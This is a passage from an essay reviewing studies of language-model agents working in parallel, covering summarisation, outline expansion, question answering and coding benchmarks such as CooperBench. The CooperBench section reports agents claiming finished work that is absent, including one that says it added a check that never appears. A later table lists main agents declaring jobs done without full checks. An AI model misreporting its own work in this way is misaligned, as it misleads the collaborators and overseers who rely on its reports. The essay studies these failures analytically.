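| Unimportant detail | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The running summaries had 2.4 times as many problems in total as the merged ones, partly because they were longer. Per sentence, they had about 1.7 times as many. Merging still did better on almost every type of problem, with 56% fewer missing reasons and 44% less repetition.

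Merging was accompanied by large reductions in most other problems, but not in contradictions. At these rates, each set of summaries has only about thirty or forty contradictions, so the small difference between 0.97 and 1.03 is probably noise. This overall pattern is roughly what one would expect if the merging model can detect that two passages repeat each other but can't determine which of two conflicting statements the book supports.

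Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4 check the summaries for the same eight kinds of problem, one sentence at a time. BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds none. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4's merged summaries scored 89.1 and its running summaries 82.5. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of that time, scored 91.1 for merged summaries and 78.6 for running ones.

With pieces of 88,000 tokens, the score for Claude 2's running summaries rose to 90.9, slightly above the 90.3 for its merged ones. A book of average length in the sample has about 93 pieces of the smaller size but only three of the larger, so constant rewriting seems to cause the running summary's problems. Chang and colleagues similarly suggest that merging is simpler because a running summary requires the model to decide at every step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the text.

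Coherence is only part of what makes a summary good. With the large pieces, Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, left out the entire first generation. Such an omission need not confuse someone who hasn't read the book. When the proofreaders compared pairs of GPT-4's summaries, they preferred the running version for its level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged version in 11%. They preferred the merged version for structure, 59% to 35%, and narrowly preferred it overall, 54% to 44%.

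Models can now read such books whole. The average book in the sample has 190,000 tokens, and some current models accept a million or more. Designers no longer have to split a novel because of its length, so the case for splitting depends on whether models read it better in parts.

### Expanding an outline in parallel

Writing in separate parts raises the same problems, but they are harder to settle because there is no original book to check against. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for making chatbots answer faster. The model first writes an outline of three to ten points, each only a few words long. Separate calls then expand all the points at the same time, usually into a sentence or two, and a program joins the results. Each call sees the question and the whole outline, which serves as a shared specification, but not what the other calls write,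 and no later step reconciles the parts.

Across 12 models, the method was up to 2.39 times as fast as normal writing. GPT-4 compared its answers with normal ones, in both orders, and judged them no worse in general quality about 60% of the time. They tended to be more varied and more relevant but less coherent, and were worse on coherence in roughly 40% of cases. The method did badly on mathematics, coding, writing tasks such as emails, and Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate in several steps. The coherence ratings left out mathematics and coding. Ning and colleagues did not use human judges, because people easily recognise the list-like answers.

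One Fermi question was how many times the Earth has orbited the Sun since life began. GPT-3.5's outline started with the age of the Earth, the date when life began, the number of years since then, and a division by the length of one orbit. The branch for the third point correctly gave 3.5 billion years. The branch for the fourth had no access to that answer and used 4.54 billion, the age of the Earth. The branch for the last point said that nobody could give a specific number.

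The fourth branch also divided by 365.25, as if its figure had been in days, and got about 12 million orbits. A local check would catch this mistake, because an orbit takes a year and dividing by 365.25 makes no sense. The choice of 4.54 billion is harder to catch locally, because it is the correct age of the Earth, the outline mentioned the age of the Earth, and the fourth point described the number to divide only as "the number of years". The outline specified the order of the steps but not the number to pass from one to the next.

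In another Fermi question, about how often people blink in a lifetime, a small model put the calculations in the outline itself, which left the branches almost nothing to add. A more complete specification prevents more conflicts, but at some point the root has written the answer and the branches are unnecessary.

Ning and colleagues addressed the weak areas by adding a router, a model that first predicts whether a good answer would be a list of independent points. If not, the system writes the answer normally. In the terms used earlier, the router predicts whether the acceptable combinations form a product. Adding it greatly improved the results on mathematics, coding, writing and Fermi questions, but made the system somewhat slower.

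They also proposed a less drastic solution, in which each point is written after the points it depends on, with their text available. The branch doing the division would then have had the 3.5 billion figure. But nearly every step in that example depends on the one before it, so the branches would spend most of their time waiting. This saves time only if the chains of dependent points are short, and someone still has to identify the dependencies before the writing starts.

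### Asking the readers again

*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that answers questions about very long documents and finds the dependencies as it goes. A program cuts the document into pieces of at most 4,096 tokens and gives each piece to its own reader, a small language model. The root, called the lead agent in the paper, never sees the document. It sends the same query to every reader, and each reader replies with an exact quotation and a short answer, or with "Unknown". The root can then send a different query, for up to 12 rounds.

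Only the root model is trained, with a reward for the correct final answer. During training, the average number of queries the larger root model sent at once rose from 1.06 to 1.62, although the reward didn't encourage this. Li and colleagues think the model learned to recognise which questions don't depend on each other. If so, it learned to make a distinction that Ning and colleagues needed a separate router to make.

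The readers stay available after they answer, which partly meets Byrnes's objection to factored cognition and also helps with details that become important only later. One test question was which of two films, *Everything's Ducky* or *Karthika*, had the director who died earlier. The document gave the directors' dates of death long before it said which films they had directed. MemAgent, which reads in order and keeps a running memory, skipped both dates because nothing yet connected those people to the question, so it finished with the two names and no dates. PARSER's root asked who directed the films, then asked all the readers again, this time for the dates.

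#### A conflict about an aeroplane

Another question was which French ace pilot and adventurer flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*. The root first asked who flew it. Of the four readers that answered, two gave both Charles Nungesser and François Coli, one gave only Coli, and one gave Jean Metzinger, who painted a picture called *L'Oiseau bleu*.

The answer "Metzinger" was a mistake, and the quotation about an oil painting made that easy to see. The other answers differ but are compatible, because both men were on board. A reader whose part of the document was about Coli therefore gave a correct but incomplete answer. The query left open whether to give one name or the whole crew.

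A majority vote would have returned both men, but the answer had to be one man. The root instead sent two more queries at the same time, one about each man, both including the words "French ace pilot adventurer". One reader quoted a sentence that described Nungesser in almost exactly those terms. The quotations about Coli described him as a pilot and navigator, and the root answered Nungesser.

This worked because the second round asked about the difference between the candidates. Repeating the first query would probably have produced the same four answers. A query that contains the expected description can lead readers to agree with it, but here each reader also had to supply a quotation, which gave the root better evidence than agreement.

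#### A princess with the wrong husband

The system incorrectly answered a question about the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia. In the first round, the root found that she was the daughter of King Heraclius II and the mother of Solomon II of Imereti. It then searched for her husband and got two replies that looked useful. One quoted a passage that identified Solomon II as the son of Prince Archil of Imereti and his wife Helene, a daughter of Heraclius II. The other named Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark. The root chose Nicholas, but the correct answer is Archil.

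The second reader's piece of the document was about Elena, a Russian grand duchess. The reader quoted a sentence from it accurately, so a local check that searched the document for the quotation would have found it. The sentence was also true of Elena, but it began with "Her husband", and without the surrounding passage nobody could tell whose husband it meant.

Li and colleagues attribute this failure to isolation on both sides. The reader received only the query and its own piece, without the root's earlier identification of this princess as a daughter of Heraclius II. The root received the quotation without the source text, which would have shown that the passage was about a different woman. The paper describes such failures as occasional but doesn't give a rate.

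The root already had enough information to avoid the error, since the mother of Solomon II must have known his father, whether or not they were married. Checking the dates when combining the answers would also have worked, because Elene died in 1786 and Nicholas was born in 1872. A simpler fix would be to have every reader return the article's title with the quotation, which would add a few tokens to each answer. The title wouldn't help with a novel, where "her" in a quotation may refer to someone named three pages earlier.

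#### How well it works overall

Li and colleagues tested the system on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of questions that require combining facts from different articles. They used 128 questions from each and padded the documents with irrelevant articles to eight lengths, from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. They compared the system with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that read the whole document at once.

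| Percentage correct | HotpotQA, all lengths | HotpotQA, longest | 2Wiki, all lengths | 2Wiki, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARSER, larger root | 86.8 | 85.9 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| PARSER, smaller root | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| MemAgent, larger model | 80.1 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 80.5 |

On HotpotQA, PARSER beat DeepSeek at every length. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DeepSeek did better up to 112,000 tokens and worse beyond that, so the averages are almost equal. The scoring was lenient, since it counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected answer or the expected answer contained it.

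Li and colleagues also gave the whole document to a single reader and kept everything else the same. With the smaller root, the average HotpotQA score fell from 84.6% to 73.8%, and the score at the longest setting fell from 85.4% to 53.1%. So splitting can help even when a document fits into the model's window. Running the readers in parallel also saved time. At the longest setting, a question took 78 seconds, compared with 876 for MemAgent. The advantage was smaller when the systems handled 16 questions at once, at 59 seconds against 102.

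These results are about finding facts to answer a given question. A request for a summary provides no such question, and the root can only query for the resentment between two characters if it has some hint that the resentment exists.

### What an editor can repair

The usual way to fix conflicts in a text written in parts is to have an editor, human or model, reconcile the parts. For example, the editor might merge summaries or do a final edit of a report whose chapters came from different branches.

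An editor who has only the drafts can fix problems that don't require any other information. When two chapters explain the same background, the editor can cut one explanation, and it rarely matters which. If one chapter is formal and the next is chatty, the editor can pick either tone and use it for both. Some of these repairs take very little work. In the emails written with Skeleton-of-Thought, the outline points had remained in the text as headings, and Ning and colleagues note that deleting them would have made the emails much better.

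Facts are different because the drafts don't show which version is right. Suppose one branch writes that a bridge closed in March for repairs, and another that it closed in May after a flood. A fixed rule can average conflicting probabilities, but it can't average repairs and a flood. The editor can pick one version, delete both, or write that the bridge "closed in the spring", which agrees with both drafts and probably reads best. Readers of that vague sentence can't tell that one branch may have been wrong, or that the bridge may have closed twice.

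GPT-4's summary of *A History of Burning* contained a similar conflict. The summary gave the correct parents for a character called Hari in one place and the wrong ones in another. Chang and colleagues caught the error because they knew the book. An editor without access to the book could easily have made the summary consistent by keeping the wrong parents.

Coherence scores make this worse because they reward an editor for hiding contradictions. Both the proofreaders and BooookScore judge a summary without looking at the book. A summary would lose points if it said in one place that the bridge closed in March and in another that it closed in May, but not if it said only that the bridge closed "in the spring". If developers trained an editor to maximise such a score, I would expect it to learn to write vaguely.

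Merging also discards material needed for later checks. In OpenAI's book summaries, a person with access to the whole tree of summaries could trace a statement back to its source passage, which Wu and colleagues count among the advantages of splitting. A reader who has only the final summary and sees that a character received a proposal can't find out that the evidence was a request for a dance.

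It would therefore make sense to look for conflicts before editing the text. The editor would first list the conflicting statements and the branch each one came from. The root could then question those branches about the difference, as PARSER's root did with the two airmen, and leave tone and repetition until the facts are settled.

For a novel, the first step now takes fairly little compute. Two hundred passage summaries of 128 tokens come to 25,600 tokens, which a current model can read in one go. At about that length, each model that read whole documents in Li and colleagues' tests scored no more than four points below its result on the shortest documents. But finding a contradiction that nobody has pointed out is probably harder than answering a question, so the model may still miss some. It can also compare only what the branches wrote down. If one passage summary includes the bridge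 closing in March and the other omits the closure, the editor can't detect the conflict.

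## Two coding agents changing the same program

A program may not run at all if two of its parts conflict, whereas conflicting chapters in a book confuse the reader. Conflicts are also easier to measure in code, because developers can run tests on the assembled program.

### The bird and the background

The best-known example comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a root that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The root asks one branch for a moving background with pipes and the other for a bird that can move up and down. The first branch builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like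 the one in Flappy Bird.

Both branches misread their subtasks because they lacked context. Many kinds of bird can move up and down, and the root never told the branch which game its bird was for. Anyone who knows the original task can reject the Mario background without looking at the bird, so a local check is enough to catch this failure. Copying the original task to both branches should prevent it in this simple case. Yan warns that in practice the user may have explained the task over a long conversation, and the root may have consulted other material before splitting it. He therefore recommends sharing the full record of what earlier agents did, not just individual messages.

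Even when both branches have that record and know the game is Flappy Bird, the bird may be made of coarse pixels while the background is smooth and shaded. The task doesn't specify a style, so giving each branch a copy of it doesn't settle the style. A reviewer who knows the whole task could accept either part alone. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". A branch can't draw a bird without drawing it in some style, even if it never considers which one.

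### Writing the choice into the specification

The root could avoid the clash by naming a style in advance. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) measured how much this kind of detail helps, using 51 Python classes. A class is a group of functions that work on the same stored data, which is set up by code called the constructor. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote some of the functions without seeing the constructor or each other's code, and a program then pasted their work together. If one copy stores job listings in a list and the other expects a dictionary, where each entry has a key, the class will fail even if each copy's functions are sensible on their own.

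The combined classes passed 58% of their tests on average when the agents had a full description that named the data structures, and 25% when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent that wrote the whole class and could see the constructor passed 89% with the full description and 56% with only the names and inputs.

The full description more than doubled the pair's score but left it 30 points behind the single agent. That gap probably overstates the problem. To provoke conflicts, Chacón Sartori instructed one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries, so a description that named a list contradicted the second agent's instructions. Without such instructions, copies of one model would often choose the same structure.

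In a second experiment, the two agents worked from the bare version and a third agent merged their code. When the third agent had the full description, the merged code passed 89% of the tests, about as many as the single agent's code. Giving the third agent a program-generated list of the conflicts between the two halves did not help, and it lowered the score by almost seven points when the agent already had the full description. The 89% result does not establish that a reconciliation pass helps, because an agent with the full description can write the whole class and might have scored 89% even if it had ignored both drafts.

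### Pairs of agents that can talk

Those agents could not discuss their choices. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether being able to talk helps. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents the same version of a real open-source program and assigns each agent one new feature. Each agent receives only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the program. It can't see the other agent's edits, but it can send a message at any time, and the other agent receives it before its next step. Each agent can take up to 100 steps.

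The scoring program then merges the two patches, or sets of edits, and runs the tests for both features on the result. The pair fails if either feature fails. It first uses Git, the standard tool for combining edits, which reports a conflict if both patches change the same block of lines. If the merged code doesn't pass, the scoring program tries keeping both versions of the conflicting lines. If that fails too, it uses a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts.

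The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and come from 12 software libraries in four programming languages. For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so each task can be solved. They also wrote a correct solution for each feature separately, and in 77% of tasks the two separate solutions conflict.

For comparison, one agent received both features. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts.

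| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents with one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Overall, the pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than the single agents. The abstract gives an average loss of 30%, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

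In a later version of the paper, for a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at the tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed as a pair about half the time on these tasks. This is evidence that the failures weren't simply due to agents being unable to write the features. There is also evidence that people can divide such small jobs successfully, since pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three out of ten.

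### What the messages changed

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs that could message each other completed 20.4% of the tasks, and pairs that couldn't completed 13.9%. After the more forgiving merging methods, the completion rate was 27.9% for both groups. Across the five models, pairs that could message each other completed 17.1% of the tasks on average and pairs that couldn't completed 17.6%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

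Talking therefore helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but it didn't help them build features that worked together. Khatua and colleagues say the agents managed to agree on where to edit but not on what to write. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. This is only a correlation, although it held in seven of the eight difficulty groups they compared.

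To classify the failures, the researchers first defined ten visible symptoms and had GPT-5 label the failed runs. These included duplicated work, incompatible designs, unanswered questions and reports of finished work that was missing from the merged program. Human experts who labelled 50 runs independently agreed with GPT-5 on 48. The researchers then read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each one a cause:

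| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents failed to share information or to answer each other's questions |

In one commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program contained no such check. The other agent couldn't have verified this report because it had no access to its partner's copy.

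With only 50 runs, the ranking of the causes is uncertain. Still, in the largest group the agent had stated its choice openly, so preventing conflicts requires branches to act on each other's listed choices as well as list their own.

#### Two settings for one function

One failed task involved Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. Its `groupby` function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The correct default was `False`, which treats them as the same. Agent 2 had to add a setting called `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order. Both settings go into the function's signature, the code that lists its inputs, so both agents needed to edit the same few lines.

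The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about who would edit which lines. To avoid a merge conflict, Agent 2 put both settings into its patch. It then told Agent 1 that the signature now contained `case_sensitive=True`. Agent 1 had `False` in its own patch and had mentioned that value in the conversation, but neither agent noticed the mismatch.

Agent 2's instructions didn't include a default for `case_sensitive`, so the choice was left to Agent 2. A reviewer checking only whether `reverse` worked would have had no reason to object to either value. But once Agent 2 had reported the value, the choice was explicit, and Agent 1 could have caught the error by comparing one word of the message with its own code. Khatua and colleagues point out that a single message with the exact default would also have prevented the error.

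#### Whether the prompt is to blame

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench team argues that better prompts won't solve the problem and that developers should train models to coordinate. That may be right, but the prompt in this experiment makes it hard to tell. The team told the agents they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and repeatedly told them to agree on exact line ranges, but didn't tell them to agree on names, default values or behaviour. An agent that writes 3,000 words about line numbers is following these instructions quite closely. The team revised the prompt several times and reports only marginal gains, but the final version was still mostly about lines.

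The article also describes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner not to add a certain piece of code and the partner announced that it would add it anyway, which the article says would be an insult between human colleagues. A more ordinary explanation is that the partner was copying the lines to avoid a conflict. This can be sensible, because Git accepts two patches that make the same change in the same place. Here the partner's copy left out a pair of curly braces, so the tests for the other agent's feature failed.

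### Results with a stronger model

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, repeated part of the test with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than any in the original study. A single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, while an ordinary pair still solved only half as many, 13.

Pairs using Relic, the researchers' own system, solved 28 tasks. In Relic, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared interface before it enters the main program. If the team adopts the rule, the software enforces it. The two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large.

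Enforcing rules seems to help more than only letting agents read them. In a separate experiment with larger teams, Du and colleagues gave newly started agents rules that earlier agents had developed. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could only read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. This fits the commitment failures in CooperBench, where agents made promises that nothing enforced.

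On the full benchmark, Relic solved 79.1% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% for the pair system released with the benchmark and using Git. Both figures exclude 183 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, that Du and colleagues consider broken. If no agent could have passed those tasks, the original success rates were too low for both pairs and single agents, but the ratio between them was about right.

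### One writer and several advisers

In 2025, Yan concluded that developers should by default use a single agent that does everything in sequence. An agent that has already drawn the background can draw a bird to match. Working in sequence is slower than working in parallel, and on a long job the record of earlier steps may no longer fit into the model's context. Yan suggests having another model compress the record into its key events and decisions, which he says is hard to get right. If the compressed version leaves out the visual style, the agent that continues from it lacks that information, much as an agent working on a separate branch would.

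Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) allowed several agents to search, review and advise, but still let only one change the code. In one arrangement, the agent that writes the code can consult a second model when a problem looks difficult. Cognition found that the writer should pass on its entire context and ask a broad question, such as what to do next, because it may leave out something important if it selects what to share. The arrangement worked well between two leading models, but less well when the writer was a smaller, cheaper model, because that model was poor at recognising when it needed help.

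#### A reviewer who starts from nothing

Cognition also has a second agent review the code that Devin writes. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of these are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The two agents often go through several rounds before a person looks at the code. The arrangement worked best when the reviewer shared no context with Devin beforehand.

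Yan gives two reasons for this. A reviewer without the user's instructions has to work out from the code what it does, and may question something the writer accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure design. The reviewer also has much less to read than a model that has worked on a task for hours, whose context contains a long history of files, commands and failed attempts. Models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows.

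These figures come from a vendor that sells the product. Yan doesn't give the number of changes behind them, the rate of false alarms, or the results for a reviewer that shared the writer's context. The explanation is still plausible, and its first half resembles Radhakrishnan and colleagues' finding that separate contexts protected answers from a misleading cue.

Yan wants writers to share everything and reviewers to share nothing. Reviewers can work this way because their lists of possible bugs don't have to match anyone else's choices. The writer can reject items on a list, but Yan says it must do so sensibly, using what it knows about the user's wishes. Otherwise, the two agents may get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody requested.

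A fresh reviewer that has only the code can also miss problems. It could notice that a bird and a background clash if it sees both, so it is good at finding conflicts within the assembled program. But if the writer had misread its task and built a consistent, working Super Mario clone, the reviewer would have no reason to object. Someone who knows the original task still has to check that the program is what the user wanted.

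Cognition itself doesn't keep strictly to one writer. In its current product, a manager Devin can split a large job among several child Devins and combine their work. Yan says making this feel coherent took more work than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and agents assumed their children had information the children had never received. One problem he lists as unsolved is how a child can report a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing, which is close to Byrnes's worry about the participant who has left the meeting.

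### Looking things up and changing things

The day after Yan's first post, Anthropic published a much more favourable account of parallel agents, *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). It describes a lead agent that splits a research question among several subagents, which search the web at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. In one example, the task was to identify the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

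This is also a company's report on its own product, and part of the gain came from using more tokens. Compared with a chat, Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of another browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The kind of task explains some of the difference between this 90% gain and CooperBench's loss of nearly half. Looking up one company's board involves no choice that affects the list for another company. In the terms used earlier, the acceptable combinations almost form a product, so local checks are nearly enough. A few choices are still open, such as the date for which the lists should be correct. But if one branch uses last year's list, a few names are wrong and the rest of the answer is still useful, whereas one wrong word in the Jinja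 example failed the whole task.

Research questions aren't always this easy to divide. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. The instruction left open which period to cover and how to divide the work. The damage was limited because the searches changed nothing. A lead agent that notices the gap can send out another search, whereas a coding agent that finds an unsuitable interface may also have to rewrite everything built on it.

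Anthropic's system also nearly follows Yan's later rule, since the subagents only gather information and the lead agent writes the report alone. Anthropic made the same distinction between research and coding, noting that most coding offers fewer opportunities for parallel work and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. However, it suggests letting subagents save some finished output directly, including code and reports, so that details don't get lost when passed through the lead agent. Several agents would then be writing again, with the risk that their styles clash.

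Reading and writing can't be the whole explanation, because the two comparisons also differ in size. Two CooperBench features average about a hundred changed lines between them, which one agent can easily handle, so splitting them has little benefit to offset the problems it causes. Searching the boards of dozens of companies one after another is a lot of work for one agent. Splitting can make results worse on small reading tasks too, as it did on the short questions in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment when there were no misleading cues. A fairer test of Yan's distinction would compare reading and writing tasks of the same size, or split a program that is too large for one agent.

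The distinction is also only a rough guide to how many choices have to match. Ten agents can safely write ten functions at once if someone has already fixed each function's inputs and outputs and the functions share no data. Reading tasks can need matching answers too, such as the population figures in the ten-chapter economic forecast.

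## Whole programs built by many agents at once

Splitting the work should help more on a complete program that takes hours to write than it did on CooperBench's small tasks. Two 2026 studies tested this by comparing coding agents that worked alone with the same agents when they could start helpers. That year, a developer also had dozens of agents translate more than half a million lines of a widely used product into another programming language.

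### Why parallel runs fail

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks. The agents were Codex (using GPT-5.4), Claude Code (using Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (using Kimi K3). A hundred tasks were small repairs to existing programs. The other 254 were long tasks, such as rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy. Each agent did every task twice, once alone and once with its subagent feature switched on. With the feature on, the main agent, or root, decides whether to start subagents, or branches.

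With subagents, Codex solved 154 tasks instead of 146, Kimi Code solved 136 instead of 155, and Claude Code solved 122 instead of 164. The two declines are statistically significant, but Codex's gain is not. Runs with subagents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens, depending on the agent, and usually took longer. The effect of subagents also varied with task size. Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% on the small repairs, but on the collection with the largest tasks it solved six of 28 instead of two.

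The researchers then read all 1,062 runs with subagents, comparing each with the same agent's solo run on the same task. Two annotators drew up a list of failure patterns from 50 runs. Two of three annotators then labelled each run independently and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They found 804 instances of failure in 650 runs.

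| What went wrong | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote to the same or related files at once | 213 | 26.5% |
| Load imbalance: side work used up the time for critical work | 166 | 20.6% |
| Work started, ended or came together at the wrong time | 166 | 20.6% |
| Agents disturbed each other's shared environment | 54 | 6.7% |
| The critical work stayed sequential | 47 | 5.8% |
| Nobody took over after a subagent failed | 42 | 5.2% |
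| The main agent didn't monitor progress | 25 | 3.1% |
| A retry repeated earlier work | 25 | 3.1% |
| A subagent lacked some of the task's requirements | 23 | 2.9% |
| The main agent declared the job done without a full check | 18 | 2.2% |
| Nobody had the job of writing or assembling some part | 16 | 2.0% |
| Subagents had no agreed interface between their parts | 5 | 0.6% |
| A handover was too large or lost information | 4 | 0.5% |

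Missing requirements and missing interfaces, the categories closest to the Flappy Bird story, together make up 3.5% of the instances. Load imbalance and bad timing make up 41%. In a typical example, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. The main agent sensibly wrote the common code first, then divided the work of writing 22 seqtk commands among 20 subagents. But it assumed that they had two hours, and it waited for all of them to finish. The deadline passed during the wait, with one of the main commands still missing, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

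These figures may understate how much conflicting choices matter. If a run hits its deadline before anyone assembles the parts, nobody finds out whether they fit, so with more time some of the scheduling failures might have become interface failures. The labels also describe how a clash happened more than what it was about. In one Codex run, the main agent had written and built a program when a subagent replaced two of its files with versions that used a different module layout. The annotators correctly counted this as a concurrent write, but the two agents had also made different choices about the layout, which had been left open.

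The subagents in these products are also less isolated than the branches in factored cognition, because they usually work in the same folder and can read each other's files. This probably prevents some mismatches but makes it much easier for them to overwrite each other's work. Finally, a labelled failure may not have harmed the result, since some of the labelled runs passed every test.

### A small gain at several times the cost

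In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) drew 30 tasks at random from each of two collections, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. NL2Repo tasks require the agent to write a Python library from only a written description. In ProgramBench, the agent must recreate an existing program, and it gets the original as an executable that it can run on any input to compare the results. The researchers mostly used Codex, with three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models, and allowed up to four hours per run.

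In the single-agent condition, one agent did everything. The multi-agent condition added one sentence to the prompt, allowing the main agent to delegate independent parts "when useful" and to decide the details itself. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes.

| Model and tasks | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
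| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

All three models are priced at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so differences in cost reflect differences in token use. Subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same condition on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so the small gains are credible mainly because the differences are all in the same direction. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, on which the single agent scored 13% and the group 88%. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the group. With cheaper subagents (GPT-5.6 Luna), the group scored lower than a single agent.

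On ProgramBench, subagents helped more on hard tasks. Across 16 hard tasks, they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

#### What the main agent delegated

In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents, and only two of them wrote code for the product. The others ran the original program and reported what it did, while the main agent wrote nearly all the code. The model was not told to divide the work this way, but the result is close to Yan's rule that one agent should do all the writing.

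If the subagents are mainly extra testers, a single agent that tests more should do nearly as well. Lyu and colleagues tested this by instructing a single agent to probe the original program's whole interface before writing anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction raised the average score on the hard tasks by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Much of the average improvement came from four tasks with very large gains. The median improvement was only 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents. The instruction made little difference with the two newer models, perhaps because GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for much longer before it stopped.

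Newer models also delegated differently. On four hard tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol started only three to five subagents per run, but they wrote 42–72% of the final code. Another model with the same permission to delegate used its subagents as testers.

#### What happened when it had to delegate

For three hard tasks, the researchers removed the option of stopping early and told the main agent to use up to 20 subagents aggressively. Each subagent was to get its own module, a separate part of the program with its own files, and to test it against the original before handing it back. No two subagents were to write to the same file.

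With GPT-5.6 Sol, the results differed by task. On delta, which displays differences between files, the group reached 91.5% after 8.5 hours and $1,201, while the single agent reached 75.2% after 20 hours and $260. The group had already reached 84.0% by the time it had spent $260. On lightningcss, which compresses style sheets, the two finished almost level. On solar, which compiles a language for blockchain programs, the group finished at 46.0% and the single agent at 66.4%. The group's main agent had stalled after 2.3 hours in that run, but two further group runs also finished below the single agent, at 54% and 57%.

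The clearest difference on delta was that the single agent had put all 7,728 lines of its code into one file, whereas the group had written 22 files. Lyu and colleagues think splitting the code helped, but they didn't test this. They did test clearing a single agent's conversation every three hours, so that it returned to its own code with a fresh context. With GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, this brought the single agent about level with the group at equal cost. It didn't with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the separate files remain a possible explanation for the group's advantage.

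Splitting a program into modules also created new ways for it to fail. In an extra case, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the language Lua and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The result passed 90.1% of the tests, compared with 94.5% for a single agent that had twice as long. The single agent passed 76 tests that the group failed, and 69 of those depend on the call stack, the interpreter's record of which functions are currently running. Two of the libraries need access to that record, but no agent had provided it. Checking the core alone would not have revealed the omission, because ordinary programs can run without giving libraries access to the stack.

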